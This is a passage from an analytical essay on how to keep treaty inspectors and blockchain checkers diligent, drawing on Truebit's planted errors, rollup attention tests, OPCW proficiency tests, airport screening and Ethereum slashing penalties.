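Twelve checkers are worse than one because they have to share the reward if several of them find the same error, so checking is worthwhile only if cheating is more frequent. The probability that a false result gets through rises from about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per report to about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹. (The paper prints 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ for twelve checkers, but that figure leaves out the one-in-a-thousand chance that nobody checks, which the paper's own formula includes.) Volunteers who have posted no deposit may not help either. In the smallest case,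 with one bonded checker and one volunteer, the volunteer never checks, because the bonded checker has usually found any error already.

All these probabilities are tiny, but the authors expect real systems to do better because some people check out of public spirit or concern for their reputation. They recommend using as few checkers as possible, plus some spares in case one goes offline. The more useful lesson for a treaty is that twenty governments with access to the same satellite pictures may not provide twenty independent checks, since each may assume another is looking.

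### Penalties and police

George Tsebelis had made a similar argument about crime decades earlier. The standard economic model, which goes back to Gary Becker, treats the chance of being caught as fixed, so a heavier penalty reduces crime. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis 1990) instead models a game between criminals and police. In equilibrium, the crime rate depends only on the police's payoffs and the inspection rate only on the criminals' payoffs, so a heavier penalty leads to fewer inspections and the same amount of crime. The police do not keep the fines, so the model corresponds to a treaty whose forfeited deposits go into a common fund.

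Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, replied that the result holds in some games of this type but not in others. Tsebelis responded with two more elaborate models in *Penalty and Crime* (1993), and penalties again changed police behavior without affecting crime.

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports an experiment at the University of Leipzig that tested the prediction on 196 people. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them then got the chance to steal from one another, and the other half became inspectors, one for each potential thief. A theft brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to see what the assigned person had done, and received 10 for uncovering a theft. The penalty for a detected thief was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 points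 in the other 15, and half of the sessions began with the heavier penalty.

According to the theory, the heavier penalty should have cut inspections from 83 percent to 20 percent and left theft at 50 percent. Instead, both fell. Rauhut (2006) put the drop at 15 percentage points for inspections and 21 for theft in *Crime and Punishment*, a set of slides about what appears to be the same experiment. So inspectors relaxed by only about a quarter of the predicted amount, and the penalty did deter thieves. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are less calculating than the theory assumes.

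That is only moderately reassuring. The subjects were students playing for small sums over 30 rounds, and *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) found that people learn slowly in this kind of game. Professional checkers have years to notice that they never find anything. In 2015, about half of the Bitcoin network's computing power was running without full checks, even though the miners were professionals with a good deal of money at risk.

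*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) also found experimentally that fines deter violations. In its game, however, theory already predicts this, and also predicts, more surprisingly, that bonuses for compliant people should encourage violations. Both predictions make sense if the inspecting authority collects the fines and pays the bonuses itself. A fine then makes an inspection more rewarding, like the deposit that Mamageishvili and Felten's checker can win, while a bonus makes it more expensive. The experiment therefore supports fines in general but does not contradict Tsebelis, whose police get no share of the penalty.

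### Inspectors who commit themselves in advance

In all these games the checker decides each time whether a check is worth the effort. The result changes if an inspector can announce an inspection rate and must then keep to it. Game theorists call this "inspector leadership". *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) traces it to work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s. The inspector could decide when to inspect by using a "roulette wheel", or any other random device whose odds the inspected party can verify.

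With the same gain of 900 and deposit of 8,100, if the inspector commits to checking 11 percent of the time, a cheater can expect to gain 0.89 × 900 = 801 and lose 0.11 × 8,100 = 891. A rational party therefore never cheats. The checks never find anything, so the inspector would like to save the money, but the commitment requires the checks to continue. With a deposit of 100, the inspector would have to commit to checking about 91 percent of the time. The main advantage of a larger deposit is that it allows fewer inspections without any increase in cheating, although the decline in checking earlier looked like a defect.

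Von Stengel's model covers a further problem for inspectors with a fixed number of visits: the inspected party can count the visits and safely violate the rules once they are used up. Suppose an inspector has two visits to spread over ten months, and the inspected party wants to commit one violation. If the penalty equals the gain, von Stengel's formulas imply a 64 percent chance that both visits are gone before the last month, leaving time for a violation with no risk of inspection. If the penalty is nine times the gain, the inspector can hold visits back for longer, and the chance drops to 17 percent. Drawing lots every month with no fixed quota would probably be better still, because the inspected party would never know that it was safe.

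### Could a treaty inspectorate make the commitment?

An international inspectorate is in some respects better placed than a Bitcoin miner. It can pay its inspectors for each visit whether or not they find anything, and a treaty can fix the number of visits and how sites are chosen. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, analyze safeguards inspections by assuming that the inspector tells the inspected party the procedures in advance. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, that party then complies.

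The weak point is more likely to be funding. Member governments finance the inspectorate, and after ten years without a violation some may well think it costs too much. The verifier's dilemma would then return in the budget negotiations. To avoid this, the members could pay for many years of inspections in advance, or use the interest on the deposits. At 3.5 percent, deposits of $4 billion would bring in $140 million a year, though depositors would presumably want that interest for themselves.

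A visit is also easier to promise than a thorough inspection. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that employs a monitor but can observe only how many offenders the monitor catches. In that model, a higher expected punishment can reduce deterrence because it lowers the maximum monitoring effort the authority can induce. An inspectorate that reports no violations may have deterred them all or missed them. The inspected government is best placed to notice a careless visit but has no reason to complain. Inspectors from rival states would have a stronger motive to be thorough.

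Treaty inspections must also be more frequent than in the game. If the violator keeps its gain, a deposit of 8,100 against a gain of 900 requires a detection probability of at least 900/8,100, or about 11 percent. If an inspection finds and proves an existing violation only half the time, the inspectorate must commit to an inspection rate of about 22 percent. With a deposit of 900, even certain detection would only just be enough, so imperfect inspections would not deter violations even at an inspection rate of 100 percent. Host governments can also delay inspectors or turn them away. The treaty could make refusal a ground for forfeiture, since refusal would be much easier to prove than a hidden weapons programme.

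A fixed schedule of random visits, funded several years in advance, therefore seems possible for declared sites such as reactors or large data centres. Committing to a known rate of detection seems harder for secret sites, since nobody knows how many there are. Where such a commitment isn't possible, designers can try to keep checkers alert by planting errors for them to find.

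## Truebit's planted errors and later tests of checkers

Truebit, a market for outsourced computation, rewards checkers for finding errors and plants some errors itself. Its designers, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), ruled out two simpler ideas in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*. A fee for checking attracts people who take the money without checking, and a reward for finding errors runs into the verifier's dilemma. Truebit therefore occasionally makes a participant submit a wrong answer on purpose (a "forced error") and pays a jackpot to whoever catches it, which is meant to make checking profitable even when nobody cheats.

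### How an error gets planted

A customer posts a task with a reward and a tax, and the tax goes into the jackpot fund. A lottery picks one "solver" from the people who have put down a deposit. Each depositor has also chosen a secret random number and published its hash, so nobody can change their number later.

The solver runs the computation and commits to two answers, one right and one wrong, by publishing their hashes. After Ethereum produces its next block, Truebit combines that block's hash with the solver's secret number. If the result falls below a fixed threshold, which happens in about one in a thousand tasks, the solver must present the wrong answer. Otherwise the solver presents the right one.

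Checkers then decide whether to object. They submit their decisions sealed, and those with no objection can send a decoy, so that nobody can copy someone else's challenge. If anyone objects, the solver reveals the secret number. If the number proves that the error was planted, the solver hands over the other answer and the challengers collect the jackpot. If it doesn't, the two sides settle the dispute by bisection and the loser forfeits money.

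The scheme works only if each party learns about a planted error too late to exploit it.

| Party | What it does not know | What it could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Either random number, when posting the task | Design tasks that produce planted errors and collect the jackpots |
| Solver | The next block's hash, until both answers are fixed | Accept only tasks with a planted error |
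| Checkers | The solver's secret number, until the deadline for challenges | Check only the tasks with a planted error |

Outsiders soon found gaps. Zack Lawrence pointed out that a solver could publish the secret number early. Checkers would then know that there was no jackpot and stay away, so a false answer could go unchallenged. In the repaired version, anyone who reports a leaked number gets half of the solver's deposit, the contract destroys the other half, and a new lottery picks another solver. Sina Habibian and Harley Swick noticed that a solver with a planted error could make both answers wrong, because the second one carried no jackpot and nobody would check it. Checkers now must choose which of the two answers to challenge before they know which one the solver is presenting.

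### How large the jackpot has to be

Suppose checking a task costs $1. With one planted error per thousand tasks, a checker spends $1,000 on average to find one, so the jackpot must exceed $1,000. The checker's income is also very uneven, with a 37 percent chance of finding nothing in a thousand checks. Teutsch and Reitwießner expect that checkers may want more money than solvers for the same computing, since solvers get paid every time.

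If challengers simply divided a fixed jackpot equally, one person could challenge under a hundred names and take nearly all of it. Truebit therefore pays each of k challengers J/2^(k−1), where J is what a single challenger would get. Someone who adds a second name receives two halves, which is no gain, and a third name reduces the total to three quarters. (Elsewhere in the paper, the same formula limits the total paid to all challengers together. Under that stricter rule, even the second name loses money.)

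Honest checkers who find the same error suffer the same reduction. The table gives the jackpot at which each of them just breaks even.

| Challengers (k) | Jackpot for a single challenger (J) | Each receives | Total payment | Average payment per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2 |
| 3 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $3 |
| 6 | $32,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 | $6 |

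Two challengers are the realistic minimum, because the solver knows about the planted error and will probably challenge it under another name. The designers accept this self-challenge, which gives solvers a reason to keep the error secret, since anyone they told could also challenge it and reduce the solver's share of the reward.

Customers pay for this through the tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner put at 500 to 5,000 percent of the cost of the task. In the example, six checkers per task would already require 600 percent. To keep the fund from running out, a jackpot can take at most a third of it, so a $32,000 jackpot needs at least $96,000 in reserve. Deposits must also be larger than the jackpot a solver can expect from a task. If the deposit were 10 ETH and the expected jackpot 1,000 ETH, a solver could submit a false answer, challenge it under another name and gain 990 ETH on average.

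### Gains that the system cannot see

The rule against false identities gives attackers a way to drive checkers away. An attacker who finds a planted error can challenge it a hundred times, which shrinks everyone's jackpot to almost nothing. Honest checkers conclude that the work doesn't pay and leave, and the attacker can then submit a false answer that nobody checks.

The designers defend against this by having checkers pick tasks at random and count the active deposits to decide whether to stay. Suppose the tax supports six checkers per task and the attacker controls a sixth of them. That leaves an average of five honest checkers per task, and the chance that no honest checker picks a particular task is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent.

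If cheaters are caught 99.3 percent of the time and gain nothing when caught, a deposit of $10,000 deters thefts of up to about $1.5 million. But if another Ethereum contract uses Truebit's answer to decide who receives $10 million, cheating is worth the risk. Teutsch and Reitwießner concede that "no penalty scheme can deter all such attacks", because Truebit cannot estimate what a false answer is worth outside the system. They leave customers to demand larger deposits when needed, and they expect people with money at risk in high-stakes tasks to check the answers themselves.

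Treaty members face the same problem. They can only guess how much a government gains from a secret missile programme, because the gain depends on that government's fears, rivals and domestic politics. Planted errors can raise p, but they don't help members estimate G.

### Making checkers prove their work

Reitwießner himself soon proposed dropping the jackpots. In *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, Koch and Reitwießner (2018) objected that checkers could hardly predict whether taking part would be profitable. They instead give the same task to two or more randomly chosen solvers, who split the fee evenly. Along with the answer, each solver submits a fingerprint of all the intermediate states of the computation, mixed with a personal secret, so copying another solver's answer is not enough. A solver who wants someone else to do the work has to hand over the secret, and anyone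 who knows it can report it and take half of that solver's deposit.

If the solvers all give the same false answer, only an outside challenger can stop it. An attacker with a sixth of all solver accounts gets every place on a task at most 2.8 percent of the time with two solvers, and less than 0.46 percent with three. Under the same assumption, two solvers are a weaker safeguard than the original design and three are slightly stronger. Using three solvers also takes three computations instead of about seven (one by the solver and six by checkers), although each takes more work because of the fingerprint. But solvers who quietly pool their work are more dangerous than in the original design, because outsiders usually have little reason to double-check. Koch and Reitwießner thought only experience could show which version was better.

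Later designers also had the checkers of rollups prove their work. *Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which computers called watchtowers recompute a rollup's results. Each watchtower combines a fingerprint of the unpublished intermediate states with its own secret key to get a lottery number, and a low enough number wins a bounty. Other watchtowers that have done the work can verify the number, and a watchtower that submits a false one loses its deposit.

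With ten equal watchtowers, each wins about a fifth of the time, so the bounty has to be more than five times the cost of checking. The paper estimates that cost at $0.006 for a batch of 200 transactions, which makes the bounty about $0.03. At these rates, though, a watchtower would be willing to put up a deposit covering only about $56,000 worth of transactions, and covering more would require a larger reward.

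The watchtowers could also agree to use the same invented fingerprint. Their answers would match, and all of them would collect bounties without working. Sheng and colleagues prove that this is a second equilibrium and the watchtowers prefer it to honest work. Their remedy is a reward for the first member who secretly betrays the group. In the example with ten watchtowers, the reward has to exceed 120,572 times the cost of checking a batch, or roughly $720, mostly because settling a dispute on Ethereum is expensive.

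Ten operators on three continents ran the system on an Ethereum test network. The trial is evidence that the lottery needs very little extra computing power, but not that watchtowers would catch a fraud. To save work, the software took its fingerprint from only one block in each reporting period, and the developers had not yet built the module for raising alarms.

*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) uses a penalty instead of a bounty. The result a rollup posts is a hash of two other hashes. Occasionally, the contract picks one checker at random, who must supply those two hashes before a deadline or lose money. This "Randomized Attention Test" doesn't require anyone to post a false result, and the contract can check the answer with a single calculation.

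Let c be the cost of checking one result, a the chance that a result triggers a test, F the penalty and N the number of checkers. Staying attentive pays when

c ≤ aF/N.

Lee assumes that checking costs $600 a month and that a new result appears every ten minutes, so checking each result costs $0.139. With ten checkers and a penalty of $498, testing after 0.28 percent of results is enough to offset what a lazy checker saves. That means about 0.4 tests a day, so each checker faces one roughly every 25 days. (The paper prints 75 days, which would fit a cost of $200 a month.) A lazy checker saves about $500 in 25 days and then loses about the same amount to the penalty.

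Lee acknowledges that a checker who passes the test may still be unable to complete a real dispute, and cites a software misconfiguration at the Kroma rollup in 2024. The two hashes are also the same for everyone, so a lazy checker could buy them from a diligent one. The personal secrets in the other two schemes are meant to prevent this.

### The theft of January 2026

On 8 January 2026 an attacker took 8,535 ETH, worth about $26.6 million, from Truebit, according to The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026). The money came from an old contract that sold Truebit's token, TRU, and bought it back. The theft did not break the checking game or involve a false computation, planted error or jackpot.

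According to CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis*, the attacker requested the price of 240 million TRU from the contract. To calculate it, the contract added two numbers whose sum was slightly more than 2²⁵⁶, the point at which its arithmetic starts again from zero. The result was so small that the price rounded down to zero. The attacker took the tokens for free, sold them back for ETH and repeated this with larger amounts until almost the whole reserve of 8,539 ETH was gone. A second attacker got about $224,000. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2026) adds that the contract used an old version of its programming language, which did not check for such overflows by default.

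TRU lost 99.9 percent of its value, and a week later Truebit had announced no plan to compensate anyone (QuillAudits, 2026). Any deposit held in TRU would have lost its deterrent effect on the day of the crash. The contract was about five years old, while a treaty deposit might have to sit untouched for several decades. The Block also mentions that the AI company Anthropic warned, a month before the theft, that AI agents could now find flaws in both old and new contracts.

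### Spiked samples in chemical weapons laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has long used planted substances to test the laboratories that would analyse evidence from a suspected attack. Its 58th such test ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean military laboratory helped prepare the samples, which contained seven "spiking chemicals", and a Spanish one helped evaluate the reports. OPCW (2026) published each laboratory's results by name.

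Of the 25 regular participants, 12 identified all seven chemicals with sufficient data and received an A. Eight got a B for six chemicals, three got a C and two a D. Between them the laboratories reported 170 of a possible 175 findings, or 97 percent, but they backed up only 147, or 84 percent. A Hungarian army laboratory reported all seven chemicals and received credit for none. The chance of losing a deposit depends on proof as well as detection, and here most of the failures were failures of proof. (A trial test for biological toxins had similar results, with 21 A's, 3 B's and 2 D's, according to OPCW.)

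To count as successful, a laboratory needs three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests. One that falls short receives no real samples from the OPCW and must explain its errors before it can take the next test. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 approved laboratories in 24 countries, four of them under temporary suspension. Approval works somewhat like a deposit because a laboratory has earned it and can lose it, though no money is involved.

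Unlike Truebit's checkers, the laboratories know they are being tested. In WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, a scientist at Dstl, the British defence laboratory, describes working weekends and long hours to meet the 15-day deadline. The packaging can also distinguish a test from a real case. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes test sets in which one container was labelled as the sample and the other as a blank. Real samples would arrive in three unmarked containers. The grades therefore measure what a laboratory can do when it is trying hard. That is probably good enough here, because laboratories would also try hard with a sample from a suspected chemical attack. The grades would be a much weaker guide to how carefully an inspector works on a hundredth routine visit.

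### False threats in airport luggage

Tests of airport screeners come as a surprise, unlike the laboratory tests. Software for "threat image projection" inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who raises the alarm learns at once that the threat was artificial, and the system records hits and misses.

*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) measured the problem that such images are supposed to counter. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. The volunteers had no financial reason to be lazy, so rarity seems to harm attention as well as incentives. In later experiments, Wolfe and other colleagues found that short bursts of practice with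 many targets and immediate feedback helped people find targets during long stretches with few.

Good scores on projected images would not guarantee a secure checkpoint, because the images test only the person at the screen. Undercover travellers also test the scanners and body searches. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

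### Who could plant a treaty violation?

The safest place to plant a fake violation is probably inside the inspectorate. A small unit could add a spiked sample, an altered inventory or a doctored satellite picture to the analysts' ordinary work. It would first give a sealed description of the fake to a trusted outsider, who would open it before any finding left the inspectorate or reached the body that decides on forfeiture, so no government would be accused. China, Iran, Russia and the United States all have laboratories that take part in the chemical weapons tests, which suggests that rivals can accept planted evidence when it incriminates nobody.

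To test the inspectors who visit sites, the host government could hide a harmless dummy, much as Truebit's solver presents a false answer. A cheating government could abuse this by filing a sealed description of a real violation and calling it a test if inspectors find it. Truebit prevents this kind of abuse by letting a random draw, not the solver, decide when an error is due. A treaty could do the same by having the inspectorate draw lots for the site and month. It should also restrict the tests to objects of no military use, such as an empty container with a false seal.

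Planting false evidence in the intelligence that governments collect about each other would be reckless. On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared by mistake on the live screens of the North American air defence command, and fighter aircraft took off before officers established that it was false. Frequent tests might also lead a government to dismiss a real warning. An attention test like Lee's would be safer. The treaty organisation could ask a randomly chosen member to state within a day how many lorries are parked at a declared site. This requires no false evidence, and a member that has stopped looking at its satellite pictures could not answer.

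One planted error per thousand checks would be far too few for human inspectors, because an agency that makes 200 visits a year would plant only one every five years. At one in twenty, it would plant ten a year, and the results would give members a measured value of p, the probability that inspectors find and prove a violation, which they otherwise lack. If inspectors found and proved six out of ten, the true rate could plausibly lie between 26 and 88 percent. For a violator that keeps its gain, G, the deposit would then have to be between 1.1 and 3.8 times G. If they found and proved 60 out of 100, the range would narrow to between 1.4 and 2 times G. These figures are probably too optimistic, because a government takes more trouble to hide a weapon than a test designer does to hide a dummy.

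## Slashing in Ethereum staking

In staking, Ethereum's own deposit scheme, offenders themselves produce the evidence of their offences, whereas treaty inspectors and Truebit's checkers have to find it. Since September 2022 Ethereum has relied on "validators" instead of miners to agree on which transactions happened and in what order. Anyone can run a validator by depositing at least 32 ETH, worth about $86,000 in early October 2026. Validators take turns proposing blocks, vote on each other's blocks with votes weighted by deposit, and earn new ETH for this work. Together they have deposited about 40 million ETH.

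Slashing is the automatic destruction or confiscation of part or all of a validator's deposit after a provable offence. The validator also has to leave. According to eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's guide to Ethereum, the offences are:

- proposing two different blocks for the same place in the chain
- casting two different votes for the same target
- casting a vote that "surrounds" another of the validator's votes.

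Validators vote on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals (now every 6.4 minutes). Each vote names a source, a checkpoint the validator accepts as settled, and a later target. A vote from checkpoint 9 to checkpoint 12 surrounds a vote from 10 to 11 because it starts earlier and ends later. A validator who signs both may be helping to settle two different histories.

### Two signatures as complete evidence

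Every proposal and vote carries a digital signature that only someone with the validator's secret key can make. To prove an offence, a person submits the two conflicting messages, and any computer can check the signatures and compare a few numbers. The messages are themselves the offence, so the oracle problem doesn't arise. Nobody has to know which block was right or repeat a long calculation, as they would in a rollup dispute. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017), the design behind the voting rules, dropped two earlier rules so that the evidence would not depend on the state of the chain.

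These checks take little computation, so the verifier's dilemma is mild. The proposer of the block containing the evidence gets 1/4,096 of the offender's balance, or about $21 for a 32 ETH validator. Despite this small reward, volunteers and large operators find offences fast. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings up to May 2023, 230 for votes and 18 for proposals. In 81 percent of them, the evidence arrived within ten slots, or two minutes.

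A few treaty violations have the same form. If a government sells the same tonne of emission reductions to two buyers and signs a transfer for each, the two documents prove the fraud. Most violations, such as omitting a missile from every declaration, produce no such pair of conflicting documents.

### Why silence costs less

A validator that goes offline loses only a small amount for each vote it misses. Other validators can't tell whether its operator switched it off on purpose or the network delayed its messages. *Vigil* (2026) says that signing conflicting messages, unlike staying silent, incriminates the validator.

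*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) works out when a group can prove who brought it to a halt. In its protocol, members who see no progress blame specific other members, and the record of whom a majority blamed over many rounds identifies some of the culprits. This is possible only if the network is unreliable less than half of the time and attackers control less than half of the group. Proving that a member signed conflicting messages requires neither condition, because two honest witnesses can compare the signatures they have seen, however many attackers there are.

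Ethereum penalizes validators more harshly when many go silent at once. If so many stop voting that no checkpoint can get two thirds of the votes, an "inactivity leak" drains the silent validators' deposits, regardless of fault, until the remaining validators hold two thirds of the total stake. A treaty could similarly impose a charge for late declarations that starts small and grows every week, without requiring a finding of guilt.

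### The accountable safety theorem

Ethereum settles its history in two steps. A checkpoint becomes "justified" when validators with at least two thirds of the stake vote for the same link to it from an earlier justified checkpoint. It becomes "final" when validators with at least two thirds of the stake also vote for a link from it to the very next checkpoint. Two checkpoints conflict if neither descends from the other. Buterin and Griffith proved that two conflicting checkpoints cannot both become final unless validators with at least a third of the stake have committed a slashable offence.

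The proof relies on the fact that two groups that each hold two thirds of the stake must have at least one third in common, because together they add up to four thirds. Suppose checkpoint 10 on one branch is final, which means that two thirds voted for the link from 10 to 11, and that a later checkpoint on a rival branch, say number 15, is final too.

1. If the rival branch has its own justified checkpoint at height 10 or 11, two thirds voted for that one as well. At least a third of the stake has then voted for two different targets at the same height.
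2. If it has none at either height, its chain of links must jump over both, for example from 9 to 12. Two thirds voted for that jump and two thirds voted for the link from 10 to 11. At least a third did both, and the first vote surrounds the second.

The signatures on a pair of conflicting messages identify the offenders. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (Tas, Adler and colleagues, 2022) also requires, as part of its definition of accountable safety, that the proof not identify any honest participant. A validator that follows the rules never signs a conflicting pair, so nobody can assemble one against it without its key. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), which adapts Casper to Ethereum's present system, mentions that other researchers have checked the original Casper theorem by computer.

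### What a slashed validator loses

*Electra*, the specification of Ethereum's May 2025 upgrade, sets the current penalties. A slashed validator immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance, or 0.0078 ETH out of 32. It then stays locked in for about 36 days, during which Ethereum charges it for missed votes whether or not it is online. By eth2book's formula, these charges total about 0.05 ETH at the present level of staking.

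Halfway through those 36 days comes the correlation penalty, which depends on how many others were slashed at around the same time. Let B be the validator's balance, S the total balance of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing, and T the total stake. The penalty is

min(B, 3SB/T).

For a lone offender, the slashed stake S is 32 ETH and the total stake T is about 40 million ETH, so the penalty is 3 × 32 × 32 / 40,000,000, or about 0.00008 ETH (about 20 cents). If a third of all stake is slashed, 3S/T equals 1 and every offender loses their entire stake.

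| Share of all stake slashed | Correlation penalty on 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| One validator | 0.00008 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH |

Before Electra, the immediate penalty was 1 ETH, and the correlation penalty was rounded down to whole ETH, so lone offenders paid no correlation penalty. Electra also raised the maximum size of a validator from 32 to 2,048 ETH so that large operators could merge their validators. At the old rate of 1/32, a merged validator of the maximum size would have lost 64 ETH for a single mistake, and Ethereum's researchers had looked for a way to reduce that risk.

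The reporting reward is now exactly as large as the immediate penalty. An offender who reports its own offence can therefore recover the immediate penalty, much like the cheaters in Lee's analysis of rollups. This does not help a serious attacker, because Ethereum destroys the correlation penalty instead of paying it to anyone.

The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, would stop slashed validators from proposing blocks and let validators leave faster, but it had not reached the main network by late November 2026. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) gave a date only for a test network.

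### Correlation penalties in a treaty

Coordinated cheating is usually worse for a treaty too. If a dozen states break an arms limit in the same month, the agreement will probably collapse. But Ethereum can penalise lone offenders lightly because rewriting settled history takes a third of the stake, so a lone double vote achieves nothing. A state with a secret weapons programme gains from it even without partners. A treaty would therefore still have to charge a lone violator at least G/p, and could use correlation only to raise the penalty above that.

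The formula also penalizes a shared mistake as heavily as a conspiracy. If validators holding a third of all stake ran the same faulty program and it signed conflicting votes, they would lose their entire stake even though none of them meant to cheat. Governments share satellite providers, laboratories and accounting manuals, so one wrong emission factor in a common manual could put thirty of them in breach at once.

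Treaty violations are often correlated for another reason, which is that states retaliate. If one government exceeds a missile limit and its rival follows, the formula would raise the penalty for both. Each state's penalty would also depend on what others do, so no government could know it in advance. It looks safer to set a fixed penalty for each type of violation, with a pause for review when several states commit the same one together.

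### 573 slashings, nearly all of them mistakes

Ethereum had slashed 573 validators in 151 incidents by June 2026, according to the *Slashings* page of Rated, a company that collects staking data. The largest incident involved 77 validators. Individuals who run their own validators accounted for 227 of the 573 slashed validators, and operators with more than 5,000 validators accounted for 243.

The losses were small. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* gives the typical loss per validator as 0.25 ETH at first, then 0.5 and 1 ETH as the rules became stricter, and 0.0078 ETH since Electra. All slashings together destroyed about 0.001 percent of the ETH at stake, which is roughly 400 ETH or $1.1 million. (The percentage is rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 200 to 600 ETH.)

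As far as Edgington could determine, all but one of the slashings happened because an operator ran the same key on two machines, perhaps so the second could take over if the first failed. Both machines vote, and eventually their votes differ.

On 10 September 2025, 39 validators were slashed at once, each for casting two conflicting votes. According to SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025), the company, whose software lets several operators run a validator jointly, noticed the slashings at 13:17 UTC. The validators belonged to Ankr, a staking firm, which shut down the affected operators within half an hour. About two hours later, Ankr confirmed that a maintenance mistake had started a second copy of the validators elsewhere. A validator with a different owner had been slashed earlier that day for the same offence. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributed the slashings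 to operator error, not the software. There was no appeal, though the explanation was available the same afternoon.

CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reported that total losses could exceed $52,000 if each validator lost about 0.3 ETH, the amount recorded for one of them. But the penalty formula gives about 0.07 ETH for a standard 32 ETH validator, or less than $13,000 for all 40.

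The one known exception was an attack on a relay, a service that passes sealed blocks to validators for signature. In April 2023 a validator signed a block, saw what was in it, and then signed a different one that took money from other traders. US prosecutors later put the proceeds at about $25 million. The slashing penalty was then about 1 ETH, or less than $2,000.

Nearly all of Ethereum's forfeitures have been wrongful, if wrongful forfeiture includes penalties for honest mistakes. This is expected when a penalty deters cheating, because careless people keep making mistakes after the cheats have given up. A signature also proves only that someone used the key, and that person may be a thief. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) examines thieves who steal a signing key and threaten to get its owner slashed unless the owner pays.

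A validator's risk of being slashed by mistake is roughly 1 in 13,600 per year. Rated lists 92 such slashings in the year to June 2026, and there would be about 1.25 million validators if all stake were in standard deposits. The risk is much higher for an operator with thousands of validators, and four of the six most often slashed operators have more than 5,000.

A state resembles the large operator. If it had 1,000 declared sites, each as error-prone as a validator, it would have about a 7 percent chance per year of committing at least one offence by mistake. If any offence forfeited its whole deposit of $4 billion, an honest state would lose about $280 million a year on average. Declarations written by officials are probably more error-prone than software, so a treaty would need small penalties for isolated errors and a way to distinguish errors from cheating without relying on signatures.

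### The stake as the price of an attack

The usual argument for staking is that an attacker's potential loss measures the system's security. An attacker who finalizes two conflicting histories loses at least a third of the total stake, currently about 13 million ETH ($36 billion). *Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) counts the system as secure if the profit from an attack is less than T/3, where T is the total stake. This is the deterrence condition with a detection probability of 1.

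Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, cite Budish's earlier finding that an attacker who keeps the stake pays only the cost of holding it during the attack. At 3 percent annual interest, holding $36 billion for a week costs about $21 million. Slashing is supposed to raise the cost of an attack from the interest to the whole stake without hurting honest validators. Bitcoin's defenders have instead relied on the threat that an attack would ruin the currency's value, which would hurt everyone who owns it.

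The attacker's profit is the harder side of the comparison to estimate. Durvasula and Roughgarden take it as given and call estimating it an open problem. An attacker might bet on a fall in the price of ETH, cheat an exchange, or be a hostile government that wants Ethereum to fail. The relay theft is a small example of an outside gain far exceeding a penalty that was set without regard to it.

Attackers do not need to own any stake if they can bribe validators who do. A fall in the currency's price hurts all validators whether or not they take a bribe, so it does little to deter them from taking one. *STAKESURE* (2024) calculates that slashing makes bribery substantially more expensive, because a validator who takes part in a failed attack loses their own deposit. Like a briber, an ally could weaken a treaty by promising to refund a violator's deposit.

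Durvasula and Roughgarden mainly study "restaking", in which one deposit backs several services. In one of their examples, three validators with one unit of stake each can corrupt four services for a profit of one unit per service, gaining four units and losing three. A state that pledged one deposit to several treaties would have a similar incentive, because once it had decided to break one, it could break the others without losing any more of the deposit. The deposit would have to exceed the combined gain from breaking them all, with a margin for accidents. In restaking, if attack costs always exceed profits by 10 percent, a sudden loss of 0.1 percent of the stake can lead to a total loss of at most 1.1 percent.

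### When slashing cannot be guaranteed

Accountable safety guarantees that evidence against an attacker will exist, but not that the penalty will be collected. Budish and colleagues argue that collection also requires honest participants to receive the evidence before the attacker cashes out, and then to agree on who has lost what. They prove a limit on the attacker's size above which no system can guarantee this.

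| Conditions | Share at which the guarantee fails |
|---|---|
| Messages arrive on time, but honest validators may be offline | One half |
| Honest validators are online, but delays have no known limit | One third |
| Honest validators are online and delays have a known limit | Two thirds |

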